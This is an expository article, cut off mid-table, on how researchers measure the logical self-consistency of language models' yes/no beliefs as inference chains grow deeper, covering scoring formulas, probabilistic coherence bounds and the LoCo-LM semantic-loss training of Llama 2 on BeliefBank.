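# How the Consistency of Language Models' Beliefs Changes with the Depth of Logical Inference

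## Beliefs, implications and depth in language models

A language model is a program that learns to predict text. It may answer "yes" to "Is an albatross a bird?" and "Are birds animals?" but "no" to "Is an albatross an animal?" Someone grading each answer separately would mark only the last one wrong, but the three answers also contradict each other, because the first two imply that an albatross is an animal.

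Contradictions of this kind do occur. *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025) reports that Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, answered "true" both to "Is an albatross an organism?" and to "Is an albatross not an organism?" It also labelled "an albatross is a virus" as true, even though an albatross is an animal and therefore not a virus. Each mistake involves a single logical step. Many conclusions take several steps, each depending on the one before, and the number of steps is the depth of the inference. Whether models contradict themselves more often at greater depth is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as a belief, a contradiction and a step.

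### Reading a belief off a model

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Researchers can therefore put a statement to the model as a yes/no question and look at the probabilities of the possible answers. Calanzone and colleagues write this as

p(the statement is true) = p(next token is "yes" | "Is an albatross a bird?")

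where "yes" stands for any affirmative token, such as "true" or "T". They then take the most likely next token as the model's belief. In this behavioural sense, a belief is the truth value that a model gives a statement when someone asks about it directly. The definition assumes nothing about the model's inner states.

Calanzone and colleagues call a belief "undetermined" when the most likely token is neither affirmative nor negative. In their first experiment, however, on a small question-answering model called Macaw, they counted every invalid answer as "false". They also tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 2,635 science statements. With "yes" and "no" as the permitted answers, the model gave 1,188 yeses, 6 noes and 1,441 replies that were neither. Counting those replies as "false" would make the model appear to reject more than half of the statements, even though it almost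 never answered "no". With "true" and "false" as the permitted answers, the same model gave 615 trues, 1,742 falses and 278 invalid replies, so its apparent beliefs depended heavily on the form of the question.

Other researchers identify a model's beliefs differently. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, make the model choose between "yes" and "no" and record its confidence as the strength of the belief. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, allow a third answer, "Indeterminate", and treat a reply with no recognisable label as a failure to parse. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, train a classifier on the model's internal activations to sort statements into belief, disbelief and suspended belief. They do not rely on the written answer because it can shift with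 the wording of the prompt and the conversation around it.

### Are these answers beliefs?

The philosophers Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that model outputs have no literal meaning. They start from sentences such as "A bat is stuck in the window", where the speaker's intention determines whether "bat" means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They extend this point to all words and argue that language models lack the necessary intentions.

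Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, raise the worry that a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs, even if its internal states represent the world. A false belief is defective because it is false. When a model is trained on text alone, however, the standard for its states is how well they help to predict that text, and a false state can meet that standard. Later training that rewards truthful answers, which most chatbots go through, could make truth a standard as well.

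A cruder argument holds that a model cannot know anything because it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet humans track the truth in some domains. They are nonetheless wary of inferring beliefs from behaviour, partly because the usual ways of getting honest answers from people, such as paying them for accurate forecasts, do not work on a model. They would look for an internal representation of truth and judge it by its accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects and use in producing answers. *Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of facts that researchers implant in models, likewise uses generality, robustness and internal representation as tests of genuine belief.

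Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, borrow what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called a "maximally bland" sense of belief. Dennett's example was a raccoon, whose behaviour people predict by asking what it believes, whatever they call the state in its head. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether attributing beliefs to language models also helps predict what they do. For each case, such as whether a patient should have a kidney test, they asked a model 16 differently framed questions. From some of the answers they inferred a single number, the degree of belief, and used it to predict the others. The predictions put answers in the right order in roughly 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons for the most capable models, but did much less well for weaker ones. The test covers several framings of one question, so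 it does not show whether beliefs about different statements are consistent with each other.

Researchers can count a model's contradictions without settling this dispute. Two railway timetables can contradict each other and cause problems for passengers, even though timetables have no beliefs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves accept that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from model outputs. The dispute affects how to interpret a contradiction, however. Smolin and Wilder treat any one answer as a noisy measurement of the underlying belief. If they are right, some contradictions will come from the wording of a question rather than from anything stable in the model.

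Defining a belief simply as a model's direct answer about a statement also lets consistency be measured separately. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, accept question-answering as a behavioural stand-in for belief, while conceding that it gives a narrow view. Others require consistency as well. Kassner and colleagues credit a system with a belief only if its answers also fit the belief's implications, and *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, looks for beliefs that hold across related questions. If consistency is part of what makes something a belief, inconsistent beliefs are close to a contradiction in terms, which makes it hard to study how consistent beliefs are.

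### Truth, self-consistency and agreement with a reference

Papers use "consistency" for several things. One is truth, or whether a single answer matches the world. Another is logical self-consistency, or whether a model's answers fit together under given rules, even if none of them is true. A third is agreement with a reference, or whether a model draws the conclusions, or accepts the inferences, that a correct reasoner would.

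An example from *BaRDa* (Clark, Dalvi Mishra and Tafjord, 2023), a dataset designed to separate factual accuracy from reasoning, has one true premise, "a giraffe is a mammal", and one that is false as a general claim, "mammals lay eggs". The conclusion, "a giraffe lays eggs", is false, but the inference is valid because anyone who accepted the premises would have to accept the conclusion. We can imagine three models that all accept both premises.

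| | Accepts "a giraffe lays eggs" | Accepts the inference | Correct on the three statements | Self-consistent | Agrees with the reference on the inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | yes | yes | 1 of 3 | yes | yes |
| Model B | no | yes | 2 of 3 | no | yes |
| Model C | no | no | 2 of 3 | yes | no |

Model B has more correct beliefs about giraffes than model A, but its beliefs contradict each other. Model C counts as consistent under Clark and colleagues' test, but only because it rejects a valid inference and the test counts only the rules that a model accepts. Kassner and colleagues apply their rules whether or not the model accepts them, and by that standard model C is inconsistent too.

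A model can also be self-consistent because it is biased towards calling statements true. If it calls every statement true, it never contradicts a rule whose consequent is a plain assertion. Clark and colleagues suspect that a bias of this kind explains why the weakest of their four models had the highest self-consistency.

Calanzone and colleagues reserve "self-consistency" for scores that start from the model's own answers and use "consistency" for scores that start from facts in a knowledge base. "Self-consistency" is also the name of an unrelated prompting method, which samples several answers to one question and keeps the most common.

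### Modus ponens, modus tollens and chains

An implication, or rule, has the form "if A then B", where A is the antecedent and B is the consequent. A model breaks the rule only if it answers yes to A and no to B. So a model that answers no to "Is an albatross a bird?" satisfies the rule "if an albatross is a bird, it is an animal", whatever it answers to "Is an albatross an animal?"

Modus ponens is the inference from A and "if A then B" to B. For example, an albatross is a bird, and if it is a bird, it is an animal, so it is an animal. Modus tollens is the inference from "if A then B" and "not B" to "not A". A computer is not an animal, so it is not a bird. Both use the same rule, since "if A then B" is logically equivalent to "if not B then not A". A model may still get one right and the other wrong, particularly when the test phrases modus tollens in negated sentences.

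Tests of modus tollens are easy to get wrong. Calanzone and colleagues count it as a failure that Llama 2 70B rejected "an albatross is not a living thing" and accepted "an albatross is not an organism". The reversed rule is "if it is not a living thing, it is not an organism". By ordinary logic, the model did not break this rule, because it rejected the antecedent. It did contradict its own statement that an albatross is an organism.

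Chaining means using the consequent of one rule as the antecedent of the next. For example, a reasoner can infer from "an albatross is a bird" that an albatross is an animal, and from that, that it is an organism. A contradiction can arise at any step, and the first and last statements may conflict even though no single question covers both.

### Three ways of counting depth

Most everyday inferences combine several premises at a time. An entailment tree shows how groups of statements jointly imply intermediate conclusions, which in turn imply a final one. Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, collected such trees in a dataset called EntailmentBank, and one of them runs as follows:

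1. Melting is a kind of phase change. (starting statement)
2. The ice melts. (starting statement)
3. The ice undergoes a phase change. (from 1 and 2)
4. Phase changes do not change mass. (starting statement)
5. The mass of the ice will not change. (from 3 and 4)

*Tree levels* count the steps on the longest route from a starting statement up to the final conclusion. Statement 3 is one level up and statement 5 is two levels up, so the tree has depth 2. Dalvi and colleagues also use "depth 2" for a tree of the same shape about volcanic eruptions. Counting rows of statements instead of the steps between them would give 3.

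A *hop* is a single inference on the way to a conclusion. One hop leads from "the ice melts" to the phase change, and another leads from the phase change to the unchanged mass. An experimenter who scores by hop asks about statements 3 and 5 separately and gets a result for each.

*Chain length* is the number of rules in a linear sequence where every rule has a single antecedent. The ice example becomes a chain of length 2 when the general facts are included in the rules: if the ice melts, it undergoes a phase change; if it undergoes a phase change, its mass will not change.

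The counts agree here because only one branch of the tree contains an inference. Suppose statement 4 were a conclusion drawn from "phase changes only rearrange particles" and "rearranging particles does not change mass". The tree would contain three inferences, but its depth would still be 2, and a single chain could no longer represent it. Deeper trees tend to contain more statements, so a score that falls with depth may reflect how many statements a model has to get right as well as how long the reasoning is.

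### Known rules and supplied rules

Some experiments test rules that a model ought to know already. The researcher asks whether an albatross is a bird and, in a separate question, whether it is an animal, without stating the rule that birds are animals. A contradiction may then arise because the model lacks the rule, has a fact wrong, or has both right but fails to combine them. BeliefBank and EntailmentBank are the main sources of material for these tests.

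Kassner and colleagues built BeliefBank, a dataset of simple statements about animals and plants and the rules that link them. Of its 2,612 rules, 1,836 are implications such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail", and the other 776 form 388 pairs for things that exclude each other, such as dogs and birds. The dataset also has 12,525 statements about 85 animals and plants, each labelled true or false. The researchers labelled some statements by hand and derived the other labels by applying the rules. They call the labels "silver" because the rules have exceptions. Some dogs have no tail, for example, so a model that breaks a rule is sometimes right about the world.

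EntailmentBank contains trees of inference steps that explain the answers to 1,840 grade-school science questions. Three trained annotators wrote the trees, spending about 20 minutes on each question. The trees contain 5,881 steps, an average of 3.2 per tree, although the paper's introduction gives 2.7. Half of the trees have one or two steps and the rest have 3 to 17, so long derivations are relatively rare. The annotators accepted a step if a person would typically infer it, which is a looser standard than strict deduction. Every statement and step counts as correct, so a model that answered yes to everything would appear perfectly consistent.

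In the other kind of experiment, the prompt supplies the rules. In a short example from Islam and colleagues, the model receives the rules "If X0 then X1", "If X1 then X2" and "If X2 then X3", along with the fact that X0 is true, and must say whether X3 is true. The real prompts use random nonsense names because alphabetical order revealed the chain in earlier versions that used A, B and C. World knowledge does not help with such a problem, and the correct answer follows from the prompt, so the natural score is agreement with a reference answer. A model could follow the supplied rules without error and still contradict itself about albatrosses, because the task never required it to recall a rule missing from the prompt. Results from one setting do not carry over to the other without further evidence.

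In both settings, whether consistency falls with depth depends on how researchers score it. A model that obeys each rule 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would obey five rules in a row only about 77 per cent of the time. Its score for whole chains would therefore fall steeply with depth, while its score per rule would stay at 95 per cent. Where a real decline remains, researchers need to know whether they can prevent it by training the model on logical rules, correcting its answers afterwards with a separate program, or prompting it to write out the intermediate steps.

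## How consistency is scored at each depth

Researchers have several ways of turning a model's answers into a consistency score, and the same answers can produce very different numbers. Suppose that someone asks a model whether each of four things is a bird, a vertebrate, an animal and an organism:

| | Bird? | Vertebrate? | Animal? | Organism? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albatross | yes | yes | yes | yes |
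| Penguin | yes | no | no | yes |
| Robin | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Computer | no | no | no | no |

Each row forms a chain of three rules: if it is a bird, it is a vertebrate; if it is a vertebrate, it is an animal; and if it is an animal, it is an organism. The table therefore tests 12 rules. The model breaks two. It accepts that a penguin is a bird but not that it is a vertebrate, and it accepts that a robin is an animal but not that it is an organism.

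### Four scores for one set of answers

| Score | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted-antecedent | 1 − (broken rules ÷ rules whose antecedent the model accepts) | 1 − 2/7 = 71% |
| All-rules | 1 − (broken rules ÷ all rules) | 1 − 2/12 = 83% |
| Endpoint | chains with "yes" to the first and last statements ÷ chains with "yes" to the first | 2/3 = 67% |
| Whole-chain | chains with "yes" to the first statement and no broken rule ÷ chains with "yes" to the first | 1/3 = 33% |

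The all-rules score is highest because the model rejects the antecedents of five of the 12 rules and so satisfies them vacuously. These five are all three rules about the computer and the last two about the penguin. The penguin also passes the endpoint test even though its chain is broken, because the model calls it both a bird and an organism. If the whole-chain score covered all four chains, the computer's would count as unbroken and the score would be 50 per cent.

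The accepted-antecedent score is 2 out of 3 at the first step, 2 out of 2 at the second and 1 out of 2 at the third. The penguin chain drops out after the first step, so the later scores cover fewer chains. If the chains that drop out are about subjects the model knows poorly, this score could rise with depth without the model reasoning any better at the later steps.

### Which rules count

The choice of denominator goes back to *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), which defined a "global violation" rate over all cases and a "conditional violation" rate over the cases where a rule's "if" condition holds. The models in the study judged whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. One rule was that if the first sentence contradicts the second, the second must contradict the first. A version of BERT, an early language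 model, broke this rule on 18.6 per cent of all test pairs, but on 60.3 per cent of the pairs where the rule applied. Li and colleagues recommend reporting both rates, because a model can lower its global rate by making predictions that trigger the rules less often.

Their definitions count a group of examples as a violation if the model breaks any rule in the group. They give the accepted-antecedent and all-rules scores when each group contains one rule, and whole-chain scores when each group contains a whole chain. The score therefore depends on the grouping as well as the denominator.

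Calanzone and colleagues divide by accepted antecedents when they test self-consistency on BeliefBank, but by all inference steps when they test entailment trees. Only dividing by all steps raises the score of a model that rejects many premises. The effect is larger when a step has several premises, because rejecting any one of them satisfies the rule vacuously.

On BaRDa, Clark and colleagues count a rule only if the model accepts all its premises and the inference. This avoids penalizing a model for rules it does not hold, but each model is then scored on a different set of rules. GPT-3.5 met the condition on 1,293 of the 3,000 rules and accepted the conclusion of 1,115, for a score of 86.2 per cent. GPT-4 scored 93.1 per cent on 1,344 rules. The small GPT-3 model curie scored 98.1 per cent on 2,649 rules, although only 1,178 rules in the dataset are valid and contain only true statements.

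A program that answered yes to every question in BaRDa would get 74.2 per cent of the statements and 59.6 per cent of the inferences right, with perfect self-consistency. Curie got 74.1 per cent of the statements and 63.1 per cent of the inferences right, and its self-consistency was 98.1 per cent. These scores are so close to the program's that Curie's self-consistency is hardly evidence of reasoning.

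Ward and colleagues use a similar filter on Leap-of-Thought, a dataset that Talmor and colleagues published in 2020. Each item has a general property (A: "a bird has a wing"), a linking statement ("a blackbird is a bird") and a conclusion (B: "a blackbird has a wing"). Before scoring, they discarded 593 of the 1,289 items, because some labels were wrong and some statements had no definite truth value. They then calculated three scores, using only items where the model accepted the linking statement:

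- *Coherence* is the share of items with "yes" to B among those with "yes" to A.
- *Contrapositive coherence* is the share with "no" to A among those with "no" to B.
- *Bilateral coherence* is the share where the answers to A and B match.

GPT-4 scored 84.7 per cent for coherence and 87.3 per cent for contrapositive coherence, while Claude 2.0 scored 72.6 and 84.2 per cent. Both scores count "yes" to A and "no" to B as the failure, so they differ only in their denominators. The gap between Claude 2.0's scores implies that it answered "no" to both questions about twice as often as it answered "yes" to both, and does not show that it was better at modus tollens. Bilateral coherence also counts "no" to A and "yes" to B as a failure, although an ordinary implication allows that pair. Ward and colleagues justify this by noting that every property in the dataset holds either always or never.

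Both datasets test single inferences, so neither produces a depth curve.

### Exactly depth d, or up to depth d

A score for "depth 3" may cover only trees that are exactly three levels deep, or all trees up to three levels deep. An invented dataset, in which shallow trees contribute most of the rules, shows how much this matters:

| Depth | Rules added at this depth | Score at exactly this depth | Score up to this depth |
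|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 200 | 80% | 87% |
| 3 | 100 | 70% | 84% |
| 4 | 50 | 60% | 83% |
| 5 | 50 | 50% | 81% |

The exact score falls by 40 points and the cumulative score by only 9. A cumulative curve also tends to flatten at the deep end, since the few deep trees barely move the average. If a paper reports the number of rules N and the cumulative score S at each depth, readers can recover the exact score:

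score at exactly depth d = (N_d × S_d − N_(d−1) × S_(d−1)) ÷ (N_d − N_(d−1))

Calanzone and colleagues report results for depths 1 to 5 but do not specify whether the scores are cumulative. They say the baseline model's consistency falls "as more implications are evaluated", which suggests a cumulative score.

Even an exact score can mix results from different depths. A tree of depth 5 also contains steps near the bottom, and a score that counts every step separately gives those steps as much weight as the final one. Some tests on arithmetic problems avoid this by giving each hop its own score.

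### Five imaginary answerers

Applying each score to hypothetical answerers with known habits shows what it can detect. Here, the answerers judge chains of L rules in which every statement is affirmative, such as "an albatross is an animal". The yes-sayer always says yes, and the no-sayer always says no. The guesser says yes with probability q, whatever the statement. The stepper accepts the first statement, gets each further step right with probability p, and says no to everything after its first mistake.

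| | Accepted-antecedent | All-rules | Endpoint | Whole-chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-sayer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No-sayer | undefined | 100% | undefined | undefined |
| Guesser | q | 1 − q(1 − q) | q | q^L |
| Stepper | p | rises with depth | p^L | p^L |

A model that always answers yes gets a perfect consistency score at every depth without doing any reasoning. A model that always answers no also gets a perfect score if the denominator includes all rules. If the denominator includes only rules whose antecedents the model accepts, its score is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Both are forms of answer bias, and real models in later experiments come close to each.

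A guesser that says yes with probability q has an accepted-antecedent score of q at every depth, so a model that says yes to 90 per cent of statements at random will score 90 per cent throughout. Researchers can check for this by reporting how often the model says yes overall. They can also include rules with negative consequents, such as "if it is a bird, it is not a dog", asked as "Is it a dog?", because a model that always says yes will break every one of them.

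Under the all-rules score, the guesser does even better on rules with several premises, scoring 1 − q^m(1 − q) on a rule with m premises. With q at 0.5, it scores 75 per cent on rules with one premise and 94 per cent on rules with three. If deeper trees use more premises per step, the curve will rise with depth.

If p equals q, the stepper and the guesser have the same accepted-antecedent and whole-chain curves. Their endpoint and all-rules scores differ. Both scores stay flat for the guesser, but as depth increases, the stepper's endpoint score falls and its all-rules score rises. At the nth step, the stepper's all-rules score is 1 − p^(n−1)(1 − p), which approaches 100 per cent as more chains break and the remaining rules hold vacuously.

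Small error rates compound quickly. At 95 per cent accuracy per step, the stepper completes 0.95^5, or 77.4 per cent, of five-step chains. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, it completes 0.99^128, or 27.6 per cent, of 128-step chains. It would need about 99.46 per cent accuracy per step to complete half of those 128-step chains.

These figures assume that mistakes are independent. If a model were right 95 per cent of the time at each step and its mistakes all fell in the same 5 per cent of chains, its whole-chain score would stay at 95 per cent however many steps there were. If no two mistakes fell in the same chain, the score would be 75 per cent after five steps, slightly below the figure for independent mistakes. Mistakes may also cancel out. If each wrong step flips a yes/no answer, an even number of mistakes leaves the final answer correct. The accuracy of the final answer after L steps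 is then (1 + (2p − 1)^L)/2, where p is the accuracy per step. At 99 per cent per step, that gives 54 per cent after 128 steps, which is close to chance. A curve that follows p^L is consistent with a constant error rate per step, while a steeper fall suggests that the later steps are harder.

### When uncertain premises excuse a contradiction

The last answerer, the coherent believer, has a degree of belief, or credence, in every statement. Its credences obey the laws of probability, and it says yes to a statement when its credence is above 0.5. It makes no mistakes, but its yes/no answers can contradict each other at greater depths.

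Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, published in 1975, define the uncertainty U of a statement as the probability that it is false. For any valid inference:

U(conclusion) ≤ U(premise 1) + U(premise 2) + … + U(premise n)

If the conclusion of a valid inference is false, at least one premise must be false too. The probability that the conclusion is false therefore cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits this result to the philosopher Patrick Suppes in 1966 and calls the idea behind it "probability preservation". Adams and Levine add that the conclusion can be as uncertain as this bound allows if the premises are consistent with each other and the conclusion depends on every one of them.

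Suppose every premise has a credence of 0.95, and so an uncertainty of 0.05. In the worst case, the conclusion's credence can fall to 0.5 with ten premises, 0.45 with eleven and zero with twenty. If the premises are independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.95^n, which is 0.513 for thirteen premises and 0.488 for fourteen. The conclusion may still be true when a premise is false, so these figures are lower bounds on its credence. Rules count as premises, so when a chain starts from one uncertain statement, the lower bound drops below 0.5 after ten rules in the worst case and after thirteen if the premises are independent.

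The worst case also depends on what it means to be 95 per cent sure of a rule. In the calculation above, it means there is a 5 per cent chance that the antecedent is true and the consequent false. It could instead mean that the consequent is 95 per cent likely if the antecedent is true. Adams and Levine set aside conditionals read this way, but note that such conditionals can lead to bounds based on products of probabilities. On this reading, the credence in the conclusion of a simple chain cannot fall below 0.95^(L+1), even if the premises are not independent.

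At that lower limit, the coherent believer says yes to the last statement of every chain of up to twelve rules and no for longer chains. Its endpoint score drops from 100 per cent to zero at thirteen rules, unlike the stepper's score, which declines gradually. Averaging over chains with different credences would smooth the drop, so a gradual curve does not rule out a coherent believer.

This is a version of the preface paradox. An author has checked every statement in a book and believes each of them, but writes in the preface that the book probably contains a mistake. With 200 independent statements at a credence of 0.99 each, the chance of at least one mistake is 87 per cent, so the author is reasonable, yet the author's beliefs cannot all be true. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, concludes that inconsistent beliefs can be rational, and treats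 the step from several beliefs to their conjunction as a "lossy" rule. For the same reason, a falling curve in yes/no beliefs need not be a sign of irrationality.

The excuse is weaker when a conclusion has more than one source of support. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 say they are Democrats. It would be unsafe to conclude that exactly 629 are Democrats, since a single false report could make that wrong, but it seems reasonable to conclude that at least 600 are, since that would hold despite quite a few false reports. Similarly, a statement in a belief graph that can be inferred in several ways can stay credible when one of the inferences fails.

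### Rules that leave little room for doubt

Many of the rules in these tests are close to definitions. Someone who is certain that all birds are animals must be at least as confident that an albatross is an animal as that it is a bird. A coherent believer's credence therefore never falls along a chain of such rules, and a believer who says yes to the first statement will say yes to the last, however long the chain is. Even if each rule has an uncertainty of 0.001 and the starting statement has a credence of 0.95, the conclusion's credence cannot fall below 0.5 until the chain has 451 rules. The preface paradox therefore does not justify a model's contradicting itself about albatrosses after three or four steps, unless the model was unsure of the rules or the starting statement.

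The reply works less well for BeliefBank, whose rules have exceptions, and for EntailmentBank, whose inferences need not be strictly deductive. Trees also accumulate premises faster than chains. A full tree of depth 4 with two premises per step has 16 starting statements, so credence in the conclusion can fall below 0.5 even if each statement has a credence of 0.95 and every inference is certain. How far the excuse applies depends on the number of uncertain premises behind a conclusion, and depth is only a rough guide to that number. When the prompt supplies the facts and rules and tells the model to assume them, the conclusion inherits no uncertainty from the premises.

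### Scoring degrees of belief

Researchers could separate excusable contradictions from real ones by scoring a model's probabilities instead of its yes/no answers. Adams and Levine's bound provides a direct test, as two invented cases show:

| Premises | Credence in conclusion | Lowest coherent credence | Yes/no scoring | Probabilistic scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, at 0.95 each | 0.60 | 0.85 | consistent | incoherent |
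| 14, at 0.95 each | 0.45 | 0.30 | inconsistent | coherent |

Probabilistic scoring would thus allow some contradictions in long inferences and reveal failures in short ones that can't be seen from yes/no answers. But it detects less incoherence as the number of premises grows. With twenty premises each held at 0.95, the lowest coherent credence in the conclusion is zero, so any answer passes.

Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, take a different approach. They treat a model's predictions as independent events and add up the probability of every combination of truth values that obeys a rule. For "if A then B", with probabilities a and b, this gives 1 − a(1 − b). They then correct for how easy the rule is to satisfy by chance:

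corrected score = (probability of satisfying the rule − chance level) ÷ (1 − chance level)

The chance level is the share of all truth-value combinations that satisfy the rule. It is three out of four for a single implication and (L + 2)/2^(L+1) for a whole chain of L rules, which is one half for two rules and 11 per cent for five. If answers were chosen by tossing a fair coin, the uncorrected whole-chain score would therefore fall with depth, while the corrected score would stay at zero.

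The correction does not remove answer bias, since a model that always answers no, so that a and b are both zero, still gets a perfect score. The method also does not measure coherence in Adams and Levine's sense. A model that is certain of the rule and gives both A and B a credence of 0.5 is coherent, but its corrected score is zero because the formula treats A and B as independent.

Any method of this kind also has to turn token probabilities into credences. In an example from Richardson and colleagues, a small model completing "A computer is not an …" gave "airplane" a probability of only 0.0055, because many other words would also have fitted. They adjusted for the number of plausible alternatives and got 0.58. In their tests of negation, mutual exclusion and consistency, current models did poorly before any chat training, and larger models satisfied some constraints less often than smaller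 ones.

Yes/no questions have fewer possible continuations, but the model's probability may still be split between "yes", "true" and other replies. A model that gives every statement a probability of 1 also passes Adams and Levine's test. To detect such a model, researchers have to ask about negations as well, because coherent credences in "an albatross is an organism" and "an albatross is not an organism" must add up to 1.

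## Training Llama 2 on logical rules and testing it on entailment trees

Calanzone and colleagues plotted the self-consistency of Llama 2 against depth, before and after training it on logical rules. They call the trained models LoCo-LMs, for "logically consistent" language models. Before this training, the model's average score fell from 0.87 at depth 1 to 0.59 at depth 3, then rose slightly to 0.63. A version trained on implications scored 0.98 at every depth. An earlier paper, *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), had used the same method with implication rules. The training changed the models a great deal, but the depth curves are weak evidence about chains of inference because they depend on which words the model had to answer with.

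### A penalty for breaking rules

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a number called the loss. Ordinary fine-tuning uses the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. This loss is calculated separately for each statement, so it doesn't connect "an albatross is a bird" with "an albatross is an animal". The semantic loss, which Jingyi Xu and colleagues proposed in 2018, connects them because it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model's answers satisfy a rule.

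Take the rule "if an albatross is a bird, it is an animal". Suppose the model's probability of answering yes is a = 0.9 for the bird question and b = 0.3 for the animal question. If the two answers are independent, the possible pairs have these probabilities:

| Bird? | Animal? | Probability | Obeys the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.27 | yes |
| yes | no | 0.63 | no |
| no | yes | 0.03 | yes |
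| no | no | 0.07 | yes |

The probability of obeying the rule is the sum of the three permitted pairs:

ab + (1 − a)b + (1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − a(1 − b) = 0.37

The loss is −ln 0.37, or 0.99. It would be zero if the model were certain to obey the rule.

Training can reduce this loss in two ways, and the rule alone gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Raising b to 0.9 cuts the loss to 0.09, and the model learns that an albatross is an animal. Lowering a to 0.1 cuts it to 0.07, but the model forgets that an albatross is a bird.

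Calanzone and colleagues therefore fix the antecedent at its truth value in the dataset, and call the result *factual implication*. If the antecedent is true, only "yes" to both questions satisfies the constraint, and the loss is −ln(ab), which is 1.31 in the example. Lowering a to 0.1 would now raise the loss to 3.51. If the antecedent is false, the loss is −ln(1 − a), which doesn't depend on the consequent.

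Because −ln(ab) equals −ln a − ln b, factual implication with a true antecedent has the same loss as ordinary fine-tuning on two true statements. Calanzone and colleagues describe this loss as a special kind of cross-entropy. The method uses logic earlier, when it combines the rule and the antecedent to label the consequent. A rule such as "if it is a bird, it is not a flower" likewise gives the label "no". In effect, the method applies modus ponens to the training data and trains the model on the results. This is useful when labels are scarce, but the model does not have to infer anything when it later answers a question.

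Fixing the antecedent also makes the rule more demanding. Richardson and colleagues measure this in bits, as the negative base-2 logarithm of a rule's chance level. A bare implication has 0.42 bits, a rule requiring opposite answers to a statement and its negation has 1, and an implication with a true antecedent has 2. In their analysis, more demanding rules can produce larger updates to a model's weights. They suggest that weak logical rules may therefore be a poor replacement for ordinary next-token training, though they did not train any models to test this.

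### Adding up many combinations

Two statements have four combinations of truth values, and each additional statement doubles the number. The tree about melting ice has five statements and so 32 combinations, while a tree with 30 statements would have more than a billion. Computing the sum is #P-hard in general, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every formula.

Calanzone and colleagues avoid listing the combinations by compiling each rule into a circuit, a fixed network of additions and multiplications. One of their examples combines two rules: if an albatross is a bird, it is an animal; and if an albatross breathes, it is an animal. Let the probabilities of "yes" be a for bird, b for breathes and c for animal. Of the eight combinations, five satisfy both rules. A circuit can find their total by splitting on the animal question. If the answer is yes, both rules hold whatever the other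 answers are. If it is no, both other answers must be no. The total is therefore

c + (1 − c)(1 − a)(1 − b)

With a = 0.9, b = 0.8 and c = 0.6, this comes to 0.608. Scoring each rule separately and multiplying the results would give 0.64 × 0.68 = 0.435, which is wrong because both rules depend on the same answer about animals.

The shortcut works because the additions join cases that exclude each other, so nothing is counted twice, and the multiplications join parts that have no statements in common. The calculation time is proportional to the circuit's size, although some formulas have only very large circuits. On BeliefBank, compiling a rule and computing its loss took 2.5 milliseconds. The rules in that experiment involve at most four statements, counting negations, so a program could also have listed every combination of true and false, of which there are at most 16. Circuits would be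 more useful for training on whole entailment trees, which Calanzone and colleagues did not try.

The circuit gives the exact total only if the model's answers are independent. Calanzone and colleagues argue that in many language models the answers are independent given the model's internal state, but acknowledge that assuming independence can bias what a model learns. A model that is certain of a rule but gives each of the rule's two statements a credence of 0.5 is coherent, yet its loss is 0.29 and reaches zero only when a is 0 or b is 1. Training therefore pushes the model towards a definite answer it has no grounds for.

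### Three versions of the training

Calanzone and colleagues trained three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2:

- The *negation* version learned to say yes to exactly one of a statement and its negation.
- The *implication* version learned factual implications.
- The *combined* version learned factual implications and had to treat the negations of both statements correctly as well. When the antecedent is true, one combination out of 16 passes: yes to both plain statements and no to both negations.

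The negation rule alone does not favour true beliefs over false ones, because a model can also satisfy it by rejecting "an albatross is a bird" and accepting "an albatross is not a bird".

The training data came from a version of BeliefBank with 1,072 labelled statements about seven subjects: albatross, adder, ant, ape, computer, cypress and daffodil. The researchers held back the 276 statements that appear in the rules only as consequents, and trained the three versions of Llama 2 on the rules and 90 per cent of the other 796 statements. Applying the general rules to the seven subjects produced 14,005 specific ones. The test set had 12,636 statements about 85 other subjects, such as penguins and oaks.

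For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model in the ordinary way on all the labelled statements. They also tested the model without fine-tuning, using few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting. For few-shot prompting, they put two solved examples ("the earth is round" and "the sun is cold") before the question. For chain-of-thought prompting, they asked the model for intermediate reasoning.

| | Factuality (F1) | Implication self-consistency | Negation self-consistency |
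|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| with few-shot prompting | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| with chain-of-thought prompting | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| with ordinary fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
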